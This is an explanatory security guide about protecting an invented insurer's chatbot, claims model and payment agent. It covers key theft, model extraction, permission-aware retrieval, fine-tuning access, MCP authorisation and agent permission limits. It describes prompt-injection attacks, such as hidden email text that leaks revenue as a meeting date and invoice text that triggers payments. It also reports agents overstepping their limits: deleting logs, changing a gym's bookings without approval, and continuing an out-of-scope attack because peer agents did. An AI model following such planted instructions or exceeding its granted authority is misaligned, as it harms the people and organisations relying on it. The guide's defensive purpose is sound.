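The invented insurer can estimate how much a stolen key could cost it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. If the chatbot used that model and its key allowed 2 million output tokens a minute, a thief using the full allowance would spend $80 a minute, $4,800 an hour and $115,200 a day, before any charge for input. If the theft began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and someone noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, the bill for output would be $302,400.

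The chatbot needs far less than its key allows. If it gives 3,000 replies a day, each using 4,000 input tokens (at $8 per million) and 500 output tokens, it costs $156 a day. The insurer could set a daily cap of $500 and a limit of 20,000 output tokens a minute.

| Limits on the stolen key | Most a thief can spend on output in a day |
|---|---|
| 2 million output tokens a minute | $115,200 |
| 20,000 output tokens a minute | $1,152 |
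| $500 a day | $500, reached in about 6 minutes |
| 20,000 output tokens a minute and $500 a day | $500, reached in about 10 hours |

With the daily cap, the weekend theft would cost at most $2,000, spread over four calendar days, but the chatbot would stop answering customers once the day's budget was spent. Adding the per-minute limit would give staff most of a working day to notice the theft and replace the key.

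These limits have to stop requests automatically, since an alert may come too late. The tyre shop's billing data took ten hours to appear, and at the rate above, ten hours of calls would cost $48,000. Spending alerts can also miss a thief's first step. One attacker tested keys found in public code by requesting a single token of output, too little to trigger a cost alert. Someone could catch this by checking a record of where calls come from for an address the chatbot has never used.

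The limits must also be set where a thief can't bypass them. A thief with the supplier's key can avoid a cap in the company's gateway by calling the supplier directly, and one who can create more keys can avoid a cap on a single key. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid rate limits while watching the victim's billing page. The insurer should cap the whole account with the supplier and reserve the right to raise that cap for someone whose login no application uses. It should also compare the list of accounts with its AI register every month, because one attacker in Google's cases had disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

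CrowdStrike also describes "Cost Harvesting", in which attackers generate usage to hurt the victim financially rather than to use the model for free (Business Standard, 2026). A customer of the invented insurer could do this without stealing anything, by running a script that asks the chatbot long questions all night. A quota for each customer limits the damage and keeps the chatbot available to everyone else.

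### Slowing model theft and inversion

Quotas and records also make it harder to copy the claims model by collecting its answers. Suppose a usable imitation needs 100,000 answers, though the number varies with the model and how close the copy must be. An account with no quota, sending ten queries a second, would collect them in under three hours. If the insurer's claims handlers each value about 30 claims a day, it could limit each of them to 60 queries a day. Collecting the answers would then take more than four and a half years with one stolen account, or about 83 days with 20.

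The claims system sends all the handlers' queries, so it needs a limit of 3,600 a day for the whole department. An intruder who controlled the system could collect the answers in four weeks. During that time the insurer depends on its records to detect the theft. NIST recommends automated monitoring for activity outside the model's usual limits, with alerts ranked by severity. A thief would tend to submit many claims that differ in one detail, such as the age of the roof, or to work through combinations that real customers rarely present. A patient thief could mix these queries with ordinary ones, which would make them much harder to detect.

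Model inversion is harder to slow because it may take few queries. Vassilev and colleagues, whom NIST quotes, found that extraction works better when the attacker already knows more. A handler who has half of a claimant's medical history might stay well within a quota of 60 while trying a few versions of the other half and comparing the suggested payments. The insurer can make this harder by accepting only real claims assigned to that handler and recording every change to a claim between queries.

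Neither measure affects a thief who copies the model's files from the server, because copying them sends no queries to the endpoint.

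## Limiting what a model reveals to each user

Logins control who can question a model, and quotas control how many questions they can ask, but neither controls which documents the model uses in its answers. If the invented insurer's AI assistant reads the minutes of a board meeting to answer a junior clerk's question, the clerk can learn what the board decided without requesting the minutes from the file server, which would have denied her access.

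Retrieval and fine-tuning need different safeguards. Retrieval software adds a document to the prompt for one request, so it can check the user's permission each time. Fine-tuning on a document changes weights that every user shares, so the company has to check permissions before training or before it gives anyone access to the finished model.

### Old file permissions and office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only the company data they already have permission to view. According to John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, this protects less than it seems to because, over the years, companies open sites to all staff, create public links and forget to check what each group can reach, so employees often have access to files that nobody meant them to read. In the TikTok sketch, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring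 file that her job ends in February. It is a joke, but Michael Bargury of Zenity, which polices AI agents for businesses, told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to staff who should not have had it.

Employees could open such files before, but few found them because they had to suspect that a file existed, find the right site and click through its folders. An assistant takes seconds to search everything the account can open, and it searches by meaning, so an innocent question can bring up a file whose name the user never knew. According to Bargury, companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on files being hard to find.

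The remedy is to correct the permissions, which is slow if people read every file. Suppose a scan finds 12,000 files that all 2,000 of the invented insurer's staff can open. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 200 hours. If labelling software first picks out the 900 that seem to contain health, pay or fraud information, people can check those in 15 hours, and site owners can confirm who should have access to the rest. The insurer can leave a site out of the assistant's search until its owner has confirmed it.

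*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and so benefits from that fear. Cancelling Copilot still leaves the files open to anyone who takes the time to look for them or runs an unapproved agent on a work laptop.

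In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Bargury instead compares keeping sensitive data out of agents' reach to Whac-a-Mole and advises companies to concentrate on detecting exposure and reacting fast. Zenity sells that kind of monitoring. A detector reports the layoff list only after the employee has asked for it, so detection is better suited to over-shared files that a scan missed than to those the scan found.

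### Checking permissions during retrieval

Once the access lists are right, the retrieval software has to apply them. It can do so in four steps:

1. The application takes the user's identity and groups from the login, never from the prompt.
2. The search index stores every passage with the access list of the file it came from.
3. The search considers only passages whose list includes the user or one of her groups.
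4. The software ranks those passages by similarity to the question and adds the best few to the prompt.

Some systems rank passages first and remove forbidden ones afterwards, which can leave the user with almost nothing. If the software fetches the 20 passages closest to a question about sick pay, and 18 of them come from personnel files the user may not open, she gets only two, even if the index holds ten more that she could have read.

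*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tests a memory filter for an assistant that talks with several people. The filter tags each remembered item with the people present when it was recorded, and adds the item to a prompt only if everyone now present was also present then. Across 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories, none of the 200,000 prompts built this way contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of prompts built by searching for relevance alone.

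The relevance search also found less of the evidence the audience was allowed to see. On average, its top five results contained 67% of that evidence, compared with 97% with the permission check, because facts about other people took up places in the results. Filtering after ranking worked as well as filtering before it, but the test fetched 20 items and used at most eight distracting ones, so they could never fill the list.

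The result is zero because the software never gives the model a forbidden item. This depends on identifying everyone correctly. When Liu's software can't tell who is present, it supplies only public items. A summary of several sources is available only to people allowed to see all of them. The invented insurer could adopt the same rule for files its assistant saves, so that only people who could open both source documents could open a note based on them.

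The access lists in a search index are copies that go out of date. If the insurer refreshes them every night, a handler who leaves the fraud team at 9 a.m. can still search the fraud files until the next refresh. For restricted files, the application should therefore check the live list just before it adds a passage to the prompt. Systems that follow links between documents need to check access at every link, because a permitted document may lead to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a defence that works this way, and describes access and privacy controls for retrieval as commonly causing some loss of usefulness, speed or search quality.

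A model can also infer a secret from documents that the user is allowed to read. Cancelled training bookings, a hiring freeze and a lease that ends in March might together reveal that a branch is closing, even though every file passes the permission check. For this reason, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that checking identity before retrieval is not enough, and recommends also weighing the purpose of the question, the situation and the sensitivity of what the search found. Software will sometimes misjudge a user's purpose, however, and the access lists aren't exactly wrong, since a patient employee could have drawn the same conclusion about the branch.

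### Who may use a fine-tuned model

*Position*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), proposes that a company give a fine-tuned model to a person only if that person is allowed to open every document used to train it.

They find each of the milder safeguards too weak. Removing names and duplicates from the training data leaves business secrets in place. A filter on the replies can't detect whether a sentence about bonuses came from a confidential file. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, but a planned merger may appear in hundreds of documents, and enough noise to hide all of them would ruin the model. A model can also leak a document without repeating it word for word, because a paraphrase of the pay policy reveals just as much to an employee.

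If a company trains a model on all of its files, the rule leaves almost no users, because hardly anyone is allowed to read everything. Training on fewer documents can let more people use the model. If the company knows who should use it, it trains on every document that the whole group may open. For a company with no group in mind, Bhatt and colleagues draw the access lists as a graph, with documents on one side, groups on the other, and a line wherever a group may open a document. A permissible model corresponds to a *biclique*, which is a set of documents and a set of groups in which every group has a line to every document.

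Suppose the invented insurer has five documents and three groups. HR may read documents 1 to 3, Legal may read 1 to 4, and Sales may read 1 and 5. The method takes each distinct access list in turn, finds all the documents that every group on the list may read, and adds any other group that may read all of them. It scores the result by multiplying the number of documents by the number of groups.

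| Access list tried | Documents open to all of it | Groups that may use the model | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR, Legal and Sales (document 1) | 1 | HR, Legal, Sales | 3 |
| HR and Legal (documents 2 and 3) | 1, 2, 3 | HR, Legal | 6 |
| Legal (document 4) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Legal | 4 |
| Sales (document 5) | 1, 5 | Sales | 2 |

The best shared model is the one for HR and Legal, trained on documents 1 to 3. Adding document 4 would exclude HR, and adding Sales would leave only document 1 to train on. An administrator can also set a minimum number of documents or groups, and the method drops any candidate below it.

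Finding the best biclique in a large graph is computationally hard, so the method uses a shortcut that can miss it. Suppose three project files are each open to HR, Legal and a different regional office. HR and Legal could share a model trained on all three files, which gives six file-group pairs. But the method only tries sets of groups that match a file's access list, and no file is open to just HR and Legal. It therefore picks one file and three groups, which gives three pairs. Bhatt and colleagues expect companies to have many documents but few distinct access lists, in which case the best set of groups is probably one of those lists.

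Counting groups also gives a team of ten the same weight as a department of 500. If the method counted people instead, and HR had 20 members, Legal 10 and Sales 500, the HR and Legal model would score 90 and a Sales model trained on documents 1 and 5 would score 1,000. Bhatt and colleagues suggest extending the method with weights for important users or documents.

### Wrong and changing access lists

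The rule guarantees only that a model reveals no more than the access lists allow. If a list is wrong, the damage can be worse than with retrieval. A document open to everyone fits every candidate in the table, so the method always selects it. If document 1 were a salary spreadsheet shared with the whole company by mistake, it would be used to train whichever model was chosen. The insurer should therefore finish cleaning up its permissions before it trains on its files.

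Correct access lists also change. Suppose each of 5,000 training documents has a one in 1,000 chance of losing one of its reader groups in a given month. The chance that at least one document loses a group that month is over 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). On a strict reading, that group should then lose access to the model, or the company should retrain the model without the document. Bhatt and colleagues leave both changing and incorrect lists to future work.

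Microsoft has built a first version of the method into Copilot Tuning, a preview product that requires at least 5,000 Copilot licences, so the invented insurer could not use it. Microsoft excludes from training any file that the chosen groups can't open, and suggests further groups that would make more documents usable. The product trains on a snapshot, a copy of the files with the permissions they had at that moment. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the snapshot doesn't change when the originals do, and the DLP and retention rules on the originals don't apply to it. The owner of a tuned agent can change who may use it at any time, and the guide doesn't mention a new check against the access lists when this happens.

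Microsoft also promises that tuned agents return only information that users are authorised to access. But its advice to treat each model as a copy of its training data is the safer basis for a policy, because changing a file after training does not change the model.

The rule would shut down the invented insurer's claims model, because the model was trained on five years of claims and no handler is allowed to open all of them. The insurer could train on masked claims and open the masked set to the whole claims department, which would satisfy the rule as long as the masking works. It could also restrict the model's reply to an amount and a reason from a fixed list, so that the reply could reveal little of a medical report. The second option would still break the rule, because handlers would be using a model trained on files they may not read. The policy should record this as an exception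 and name the executive who accepted it.

### When somebody else will read the reply

Even a correct permission check can fail if it covers only the person who asks. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an outsider who emails an employee to suggest a meeting. Hidden in the message is an instruction for any AI that reads it to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches the figure. When the employee asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests meeting on 7 May. The date looks ordinary to her, so she sends the reply, which reveals the figure to the outsider.

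The employee is allowed to open the revenue figures, so a check on her account finds nothing wrong. A filter that looks for financial data misses the leak because the figures are encoded as a date, and detectors for hidden instructions catch only some of them. A day of the month can convey only 31 values, but the outsider can write again to get more. The same trick works in a shared document, where one author can hide an instruction that takes effect when another asks the assistant to improve the text.

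Bhatt and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on recognising the attack. Before any document enters the prompt, the system confirms that everyone involved may open it, including all recipients, anyone copied in and, if the assistant is writing in a shared document, everyone who can read that document. The outsider can't open the revenue figures, so they stay out of the prompt when the assistant drafts a reply to him. If the employee reviews drafts, the system may instead ask for her explicit consent to use the document, but if the assistant sends mail automatically, the system leaves the document out. Fine-tuned models need the same check, and when none passes, as with most outsiders, the system uses a general public model.

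This makes the assistant less useful. Suppose each recipient can open 60% of the files that the sender can, independently of the others. The assistant can then use 60% of the sender's files with one recipient, 22% with three and 8% with five. Colleagues in one team usually have similar access, so the real decline would be slower, but a message to several departments could lose most of its background material. Liu's test found no loss, but it counted only the material that everyone present was entitled to see, so it didn't measure this effect.

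The problem is greatest with outside recipients. A customer of the hypothetical insurer has no account on its file system, so under a literal permission check she can't open any files. The office assistant then can't use her claim file to write to her about her claim, which is the job the insurer bought it for. The insurer would have to treat each customer as allowed to read her own records, and keep payment guidelines and claim handlers' private notes in separate files.

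Asking the employee for consent covers other cases, but it makes an exact rule depend on people, who make mistakes. If 300 staff at the insurer each received ten requests a day, they would soon approve them without reading. Naming the file in the request still helps, because an employee is more likely to question "Use the revenue forecast in a reply about a meeting?" than a request that shows only "7 May".

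The rule protects only secrecy. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant promise a payment that the insurer never approved.

### Exact rules and methods that accept some error

Bhatt and colleagues argue that only exact enforcement can reliably prevent leaks, because a defence that works most of the time still lets some attacks through. Other researchers accept some errors in return for rules that are easier to write or that work within a single file.

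*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to enforce access by role. An administrator describes each role in a paragraph of ordinary sentences and rewrites that paragraph to change the role. The model compares the user's question with the role before the search, then checks the answer against the role afterwards. The researchers tested the system on 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each type of character should learn only about its own spells. The test had 389 questions, 261 of which the system was supposed to block.

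The best version made the right decision 85% of the time. It caught 91% of the forbidden questions and let the other 9% through. Of the questions it blocked, 87% were forbidden, which combines with the 91% catch rate to give an F1 score of 89%. These figures imply that it refused about 28% of the legitimate questions.

Ten thousand questions with the same mix as the test would produce about 600 leaks and 900 wrong refusals. But two-thirds of the test questions were forbidden, which would be very unusual in an office. If only 1% were forbidden, 10,000 questions would produce about 9 leaks and 2,700 wrong refusals, and staff would probably stop using the tool because of the refusals before anyone noticed the leaks.

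An exact filter on role labels scored 91% and 93% in the same test. Some of its errors occurred because the search missed the right document, and others because the model answered from its own knowledge of a famous game, so the scores do not necessarily show that exact rules fail. No public model has learned the invented insurer's claims, so the insurer would face leaks from a model's own knowledge mainly with a fine-tuned model.

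*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses files that a user may read only in part. Its software slightly adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, to steer the reply away from details the user may not see. The adjustments are learned separately for each permission level. In tests on medical records with two models, the better version of the software leaked restricted details in none of the first model's replies and 2.5% of the second's, compared with 9% and 42% when the permissions were only stated in the prompt. When prompts told the first model to ignore its rules or pretend the user was an administrator, the better version leaked in 1% of cases, compared with 14% with permissions stated in the prompt.

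| Method | Leaks per 10,000 requests that involve forbidden material | Leaks per 10,000 ordinary requests, if 1% involve such material |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions stated in the prompt (Sun and colleagues) | 900 to 4,220 | 9 to 42 |
| Language model checks questions and answers (Lorenzo and colleagues) | 900 | 9 |
| Exact filter on role labels, same test | 200 | 2 |
| PERMIT, better version | 0 to 250 | 0 to 2.5 |
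| PERMIT, better version, under attack | 100 | 1 |
| Permission check before the model sees anything (Liu) | 0 | 0 |

Liu's zero in the table follows from how the software works, while PERMIT's zero is a count of leaks found in testing. Even after 3,000 tests without a leak, the true leak rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

The averages also cover only a single attempt, but someone who wants a forbidden document will rephrase the question until it works. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of a leak, a claims handler at the invented insurer, who might be allowed 60 queries a day, would have a 45% chance of getting the document in a day. At 9% per attempt, 25 attempts would give a 91% chance. An access list blocks the document every time, however the user words the question.

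A language model is a poor substitute for access rules when those rules are simple. In *LLMAC*, Zisad (2026) trained one to decide who may do what in a system for submitting and grading homework, and it was right 98.5% of the time. The labels in the training data came from applying rules such as "only the author may submit", so the system could already have enforced them exactly. Zisad leaves prompt injection to future work.

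A model is more useful where people request access in free text. Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, had a model judge such requests against written policies. It gave conditional approval to three of the five requests that it should have refused. It refused all five after the researchers added fixed grounds for refusal, such as a missing purpose or no agreement with an outside recipient. Because there were only five such requests, the margin of error includes a true refusal rate as low as 57%.

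The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to access control. Lorenzo and colleagues concede that their error rate may be too high for classified or heavily regulated data. Exact checks are reliable but can't detect a wrong access list, a secret paragraph in an open file, or a conclusion drawn from several open files. It makes sense to apply the access list first and use the less certain methods for what it can't express.

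The invented insurer's policy could accept a filter with a known error rate as the only barrier for internal data, provided that the users are identified staff and repeated attempts would appear in the log. At 10,000 questions a week, a leak rate like ARBITER's would let nine people read something meant for another department, which is awkward but tolerable. However, the rate of wrong refusals would have to fall a long way before the insurer could use the filter. For confidential claim files, the insurer could use such a filter to hide parts of a file from someone who may open the rest, but never in place of the access check. Medical reports should be separate files with their own access lists, so that the exact check covers them. The insurer also has to measure the error rate on its own documents, because results on game spells or somebody else's medical records may not hold for claims.

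## Setting limits on agents

An access list that keeps documents out of a model's replies doesn't limit what the model does with tools. An agent can pay the wrong person, delete a record or change a booking, and these mistakes are harder to undo than a wrong answer. Suppose the invented insurer turns its claims model into an agent that reads claims, drafts letters and pays claims of up to €200. The agent's permissions in the claims and payment systems then determine how much damage it can do, whether the cause is a misread invoice or an attack.

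*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches. Its owner has given it write access to every file. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

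Harm can also occur without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal.

### Delegated authority and the confused deputy

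*Delegated authority* is permission that one party gives another to act on its behalf within set limits. The insurer delegates authority to a claims handler to settle claims, and she passes part of it on when she gives a claim to the agent. An agent with more authority than the person whose instructions it follows can be open to a *confused deputy* attack, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its wider rights for them.

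A claimant with no authority to order a payment from the hypothetical insurer can still submit an invoice with hidden text saying that a supervisor has approved €200. The agent that reads the invoice may then pay him. The agent's login is genuine, the amount is within its limit, and the log shows an ordinary payment. The joint guidance describes a similar attack on a purchasing agent, in which normal-looking logs delay detection.

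Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports a survey by 1Password, a password manager vendor. In the survey, 47% of developers had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. In 1Password's own tests, models recognised phishing almost perfectly but didn't always stop when they encountered it during a task. The payment system therefore has to check each payment itself.

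The agencies also warn that a system that checks permissions only when an agent starts can keep allowing actions based on outdated permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that only 34% of surveyed companies check an agent's authority at the moment it acts.

### Whose account the agent uses

The insurer can give the agent an account of its own, lend it the handler's login, or issue it a narrow permission for each claim. With 60 handlers each valuing about 30 claims a day, the three designs would differ like this:

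| | Agent's own account | Handler's full rights | Permission for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | All 1,800 claims the department handles that day | The handler's claims, mail and shared files, and payments up to her own limit | One claim, one draft letter and one payment of up to €200 |
| When access ends | When someone disables the account | When someone revokes the connection | After 15 minutes |
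| What the log shows | "Claims agent paid €180" | "Handler 17 paid €180" | "Claims agent, acting for handler 17 on claim 4471, paid €180" |
| What an investigator can't tell | Who asked for the payment | Whether the handler or the agent paid | Whether the handler understood what she was delegating |

An agent that borrows its handler's access rights can do nothing that the handler couldn't do herself, so a junior employee can't use it to reach a senior colleague's files. But Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) points out that those rights may include privileges an employee has collected over years. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026), the agent's access may also stay the same when its creator changes roles.

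Many companies mix these designs. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, found that 52% used an application or workload identity for agents, 43% a shared account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Convenience may explain some of this, since 20% said it took four to ten days to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent.

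Single-task permissions work best when the agent also has its own identity, because the log can then record both the agent and the person it acts for. NIST staff recommend this combination in *Back to the Future*. The extra work is defining the tasks and running the token service that issues short-lived permissions.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An *MCP server* offers tools, such as "pay claim", and an *MCP client* inside the agent's application calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision of 28 July, builds on OAuth, the technology behind the "allow this app to read your mail" screens. If the invented insurer put its payment tool on an MCP server, a payment would go through these steps:

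1. The client calls the payment server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to get one and which *scopes*, or types of permission, it needs.
2. The client finds the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and identifies itself.
3. The handler logs in through her browser and approves the request, which has to name the payment server.
4. The authorisation server gives the client an access token.
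5. The client attaches the token to every call. The payment server must confirm each time that the token is valid and meant for it.
6. If a later action needs another scope, the server should name it. The client can then request a new token that covers both the old and the new scopes.

The fifth step limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, because a token for the letter server doesn't work at the payment server. The specification also forbids servers from passing on a client's token. If the payment server forwarded the handler's token to another system, that system couldn't tell whether the call came from the handler's client or the payment server.

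The specification leaves three gaps for the insurer to fill. Authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine take credentials from their environment, which may include any key a developer has left there. Permissions also accumulate, since step 6 adds scopes without removing any. Finally, a client may receive a *refresh token*, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the handler again, so access can continue after a 15-minute token expires. The insurer could configure its authorisation server not to issue refresh tokens to this agent.

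A scope such as "make payments" also doesn't limit how much an agent can pay. NIST's staff point to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for finer permissions, which can specify an amount and a payee. But a valid token shows only that the handler granted the permission, so a payment prompted by a hidden instruction would carry the same token as a legitimate one.

Companies also have to find MCP servers before they can secure them. In a Salt Labs survey cited in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 33% of respondents had found an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server in the past year.

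### The permission sheet

The invented insurer needs to write down what its agent may do, in terms the claims and payment systems can enforce. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that only a quarter of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named such limits among their two main controls, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. A limit in the payment system holds even when the model ignores the instructions in its system prompt.

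| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle simple property claims; may not refuse a claim or handle one involving an injury |
| Owner | The head of claims, by name |
| Identity | Its own account, plus a 15-minute permission for each claim |
| Allowed tools | Read claim, save draft letter, pay claim |
| Limit on reading | Only the claim in hand; 200 claims a day |
| Limit on letters | Drafts only, which a handler reads and sends; 200 a day |
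| Limit on each payment | €200; one payment per claim without approval; only to a bank account the customer registered at least 30 days ago |
| Daily limit on payments | 40 payments and €5,000 in total, including approved payments, across all copies of the agent; weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00 |
| Needs a handler's approval | A second payment on a claim; a payment to a newly registered account |
| Never allowed | Payments above €200; changing bank details, logs or its own permissions; passing work to other agents |
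| Log | Agent, handler, claim, tool, amount, result and any approval |
| Emergency stop | Any claims supervisor or security analyst can revoke its tokens and end its running sessions |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027; suspended after 30 days without a run |

The owner comes from the business because the head of claims can judge whether faster payments are worth the risk. The security team still sets the technical limits and makes sure the emergency stop works.

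The expiry date deals with agents that people stop using. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents Arrakis Security examined had not run in 60 days but still had working access. Some of these may run only once a quarter, so the share that people have abandoned may be lower. An outsider could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address without proving who they were.

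### The worst daily loss

The €200 limit alone would do little. An agent that made a payment every ten seconds could pay out €1.7 million in a day, so the total depends on the other limits:

| Limits in force | Most the agent can pay in a day |
|---|---|
| €200 per payment | €1,728,000 |
| The same, from 8:00 to 18:00 only | €720,000 |
| The same, with 40 payments a day | €8,000 |
| The same, with €5,000 a day in total | €5,000 |

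The worst daily loss is therefore €5,000, assuming every payment is wrong and the insurer recovers nothing. If payments on a normal day total €3,300 (30 payments averaging €110), the limit rarely blocks legitimate ones.

An attacker could reach the €5,000 daily limit in about four minutes, with 25 payments of €200. If the attack started late on Friday and nobody noticed until 9:00 on Monday, the loss would be €10,000, because the limit would reset at 8:00. As with the chatbot's key, a rate limit gives more time to respond. At ten payments an hour, the attacker would need about two hours to reach €5,000.

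Slow fraud is harder to stop. Someone who always claimed a little under €200 could stay within every limit, and losses at the daily maximum would total €1.25 million over a year of 250 working days. The head of claims could check 20 random payments each week. If one payment in ten were fraudulent, 88% of these samples would include at least one fraudulent payment (1 − 0.9²⁰), though she would still have to recognise it.

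The calculation covers only money, but the agent can also leak data through a payment if it writes the reference line that appears on the recipient's bank statement. At 140 characters per payment, 40 payments a day could carry 5,600 characters, or about two pages of another person's claim. The payment system should therefore fill in the reference itself.

### Human approval

Human approval can catch mistakes that numerical limits cannot. A €180 payment for a broken window is within the limits whether or not the window is broken, but a handler may notice that the photograph shows a different house. A person can also stop a confused deputy attack by asking why the agent is trying to make the payment. In Baron's survey, 53% of organisations used human approval or review for high-impact actions.

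The weakness of approval requests is habit, as with the office assistant's consent requests. NIST's staff warn that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" just to keep work moving, and compare this to attackers sending login prompts until a tired user accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but they give no measured approval rates for agents. The nearest figure in Delinea's 2026 survey, which Help Net Security reports, is that 76% of employees had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. This shows that people avoid approval steps, but not that those who follow them stop reading the requests.

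A hypothetical example shows how much human review depends on the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 50 harmful actions in 250 working days. Suppose also that a careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions she sees, while one who approves by habit catches 10%.

| Approval rule | Requests a day | Harmful actions that get through in a year |
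|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 50 |
| Every action, with a careful reviewer | 200 | 5 |
| Every action, with approval by habit | 200 | 45 |
| The 20 riskiest actions, with a careful reviewer | 20 | 14 |

The last row assumes that the 20 riskiest actions include 80% of the harmful ones. Asking for approval less often would let through more harmful actions than careful review of every request, but few people could keep carefully reviewing 200 requests a day.

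Under the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the payment system, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may describe the payment misleadingly.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. This is cheaper, but the agents may share a weakness. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in 2026, one of them recorded that the attack was out of scope but continued because its peers were doing it.

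The insurer can measure its handlers' attention as it measures its DLP software, by planting test cases. If handlers approved 6 of 20 planted requests that they should have refused, their true error rate on such requests would probably be between 15% and 52%. That would be high enough to justify sending them fewer requests or lowering the payment limit.

### How often agents exceed their permissions

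In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". In its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 8% said this never happened. Zenity, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, describes violations as routine for nine in ten organisations. That figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including anyone who didn't know. The survey results describe agents in use when respondents answered, in September and November 2025.

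Other surveys give roughly similar figures for different questions:

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 | 53% said agents exceeded permissions occasionally or sometimes |
| Enterprise Management Associates, for Cequence | 202 | 65% had seen agents act outside their intended scope |
| Salt Labs | Over 380 | 49.8% confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action in the past year |
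| 1Password | 1,000 | At about 40% of organisations, agents reached data outside their approval |

The companies behind these surveys all sell security products, and the answers depend on what respondents count as a violation. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers emails one for a quote. The agent has exceeded its authority but may have done no harm. In the survey for Cequence, 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation.

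In the survey for Zenity, 58% of respondents said that detection and response took five hours or longer. The hypothetical insurer's agent could spend its daily allowance in minutes. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% required human approval when an agent exceeded its scope, 24% required a log entry, and only 11% blocked the action automatically. The insurer's payment system should refuse any payment over the limit, because asking a person each time would add to the requests that handlers learn to approve without checking.

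### Official guidance on agents

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May, is more cautious than the practice these surveys describe. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the invented insurer's agent does not meet the second condition because its claim files are confidential even with injury claims excluded, so the insurer would need to record another exception.

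The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's freedom in stages. The insurer could let the agent only draft letters for the first three months. It could then allow payments of up to €50, which would cut the worst daily loss to €2,000 (40 × €50), and raise the limit to €200 once the weekly samples showed few errors.

NIST has not yet issued control requirements for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a user. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. NIST also has not published its planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. For now, an auditor would have to judge the insurer's agent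 against the joint guidance and the insurer's own permission sheet.

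## Protecting the machines, software and model files

Logins, quotas and limits on agents don't stop an intruder who takes over the server running the fictional insurer's claims model, so the policy must also cover that server and everything installed on it.

### The layers under the claims model

Suppose the insurer runs the model on one server in its own data centre. The server's *graphics processors* (GPUs) do the model's arithmetic. A *container*, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs, keeps that program apart from others on the machine. Inside the container, *serving software* loads the model and answers requests. The insurer uses vLLM, a popular open-source program. It reads the weights from files, holds a few passwords and keys, and exchanges data with the claims system over the network.

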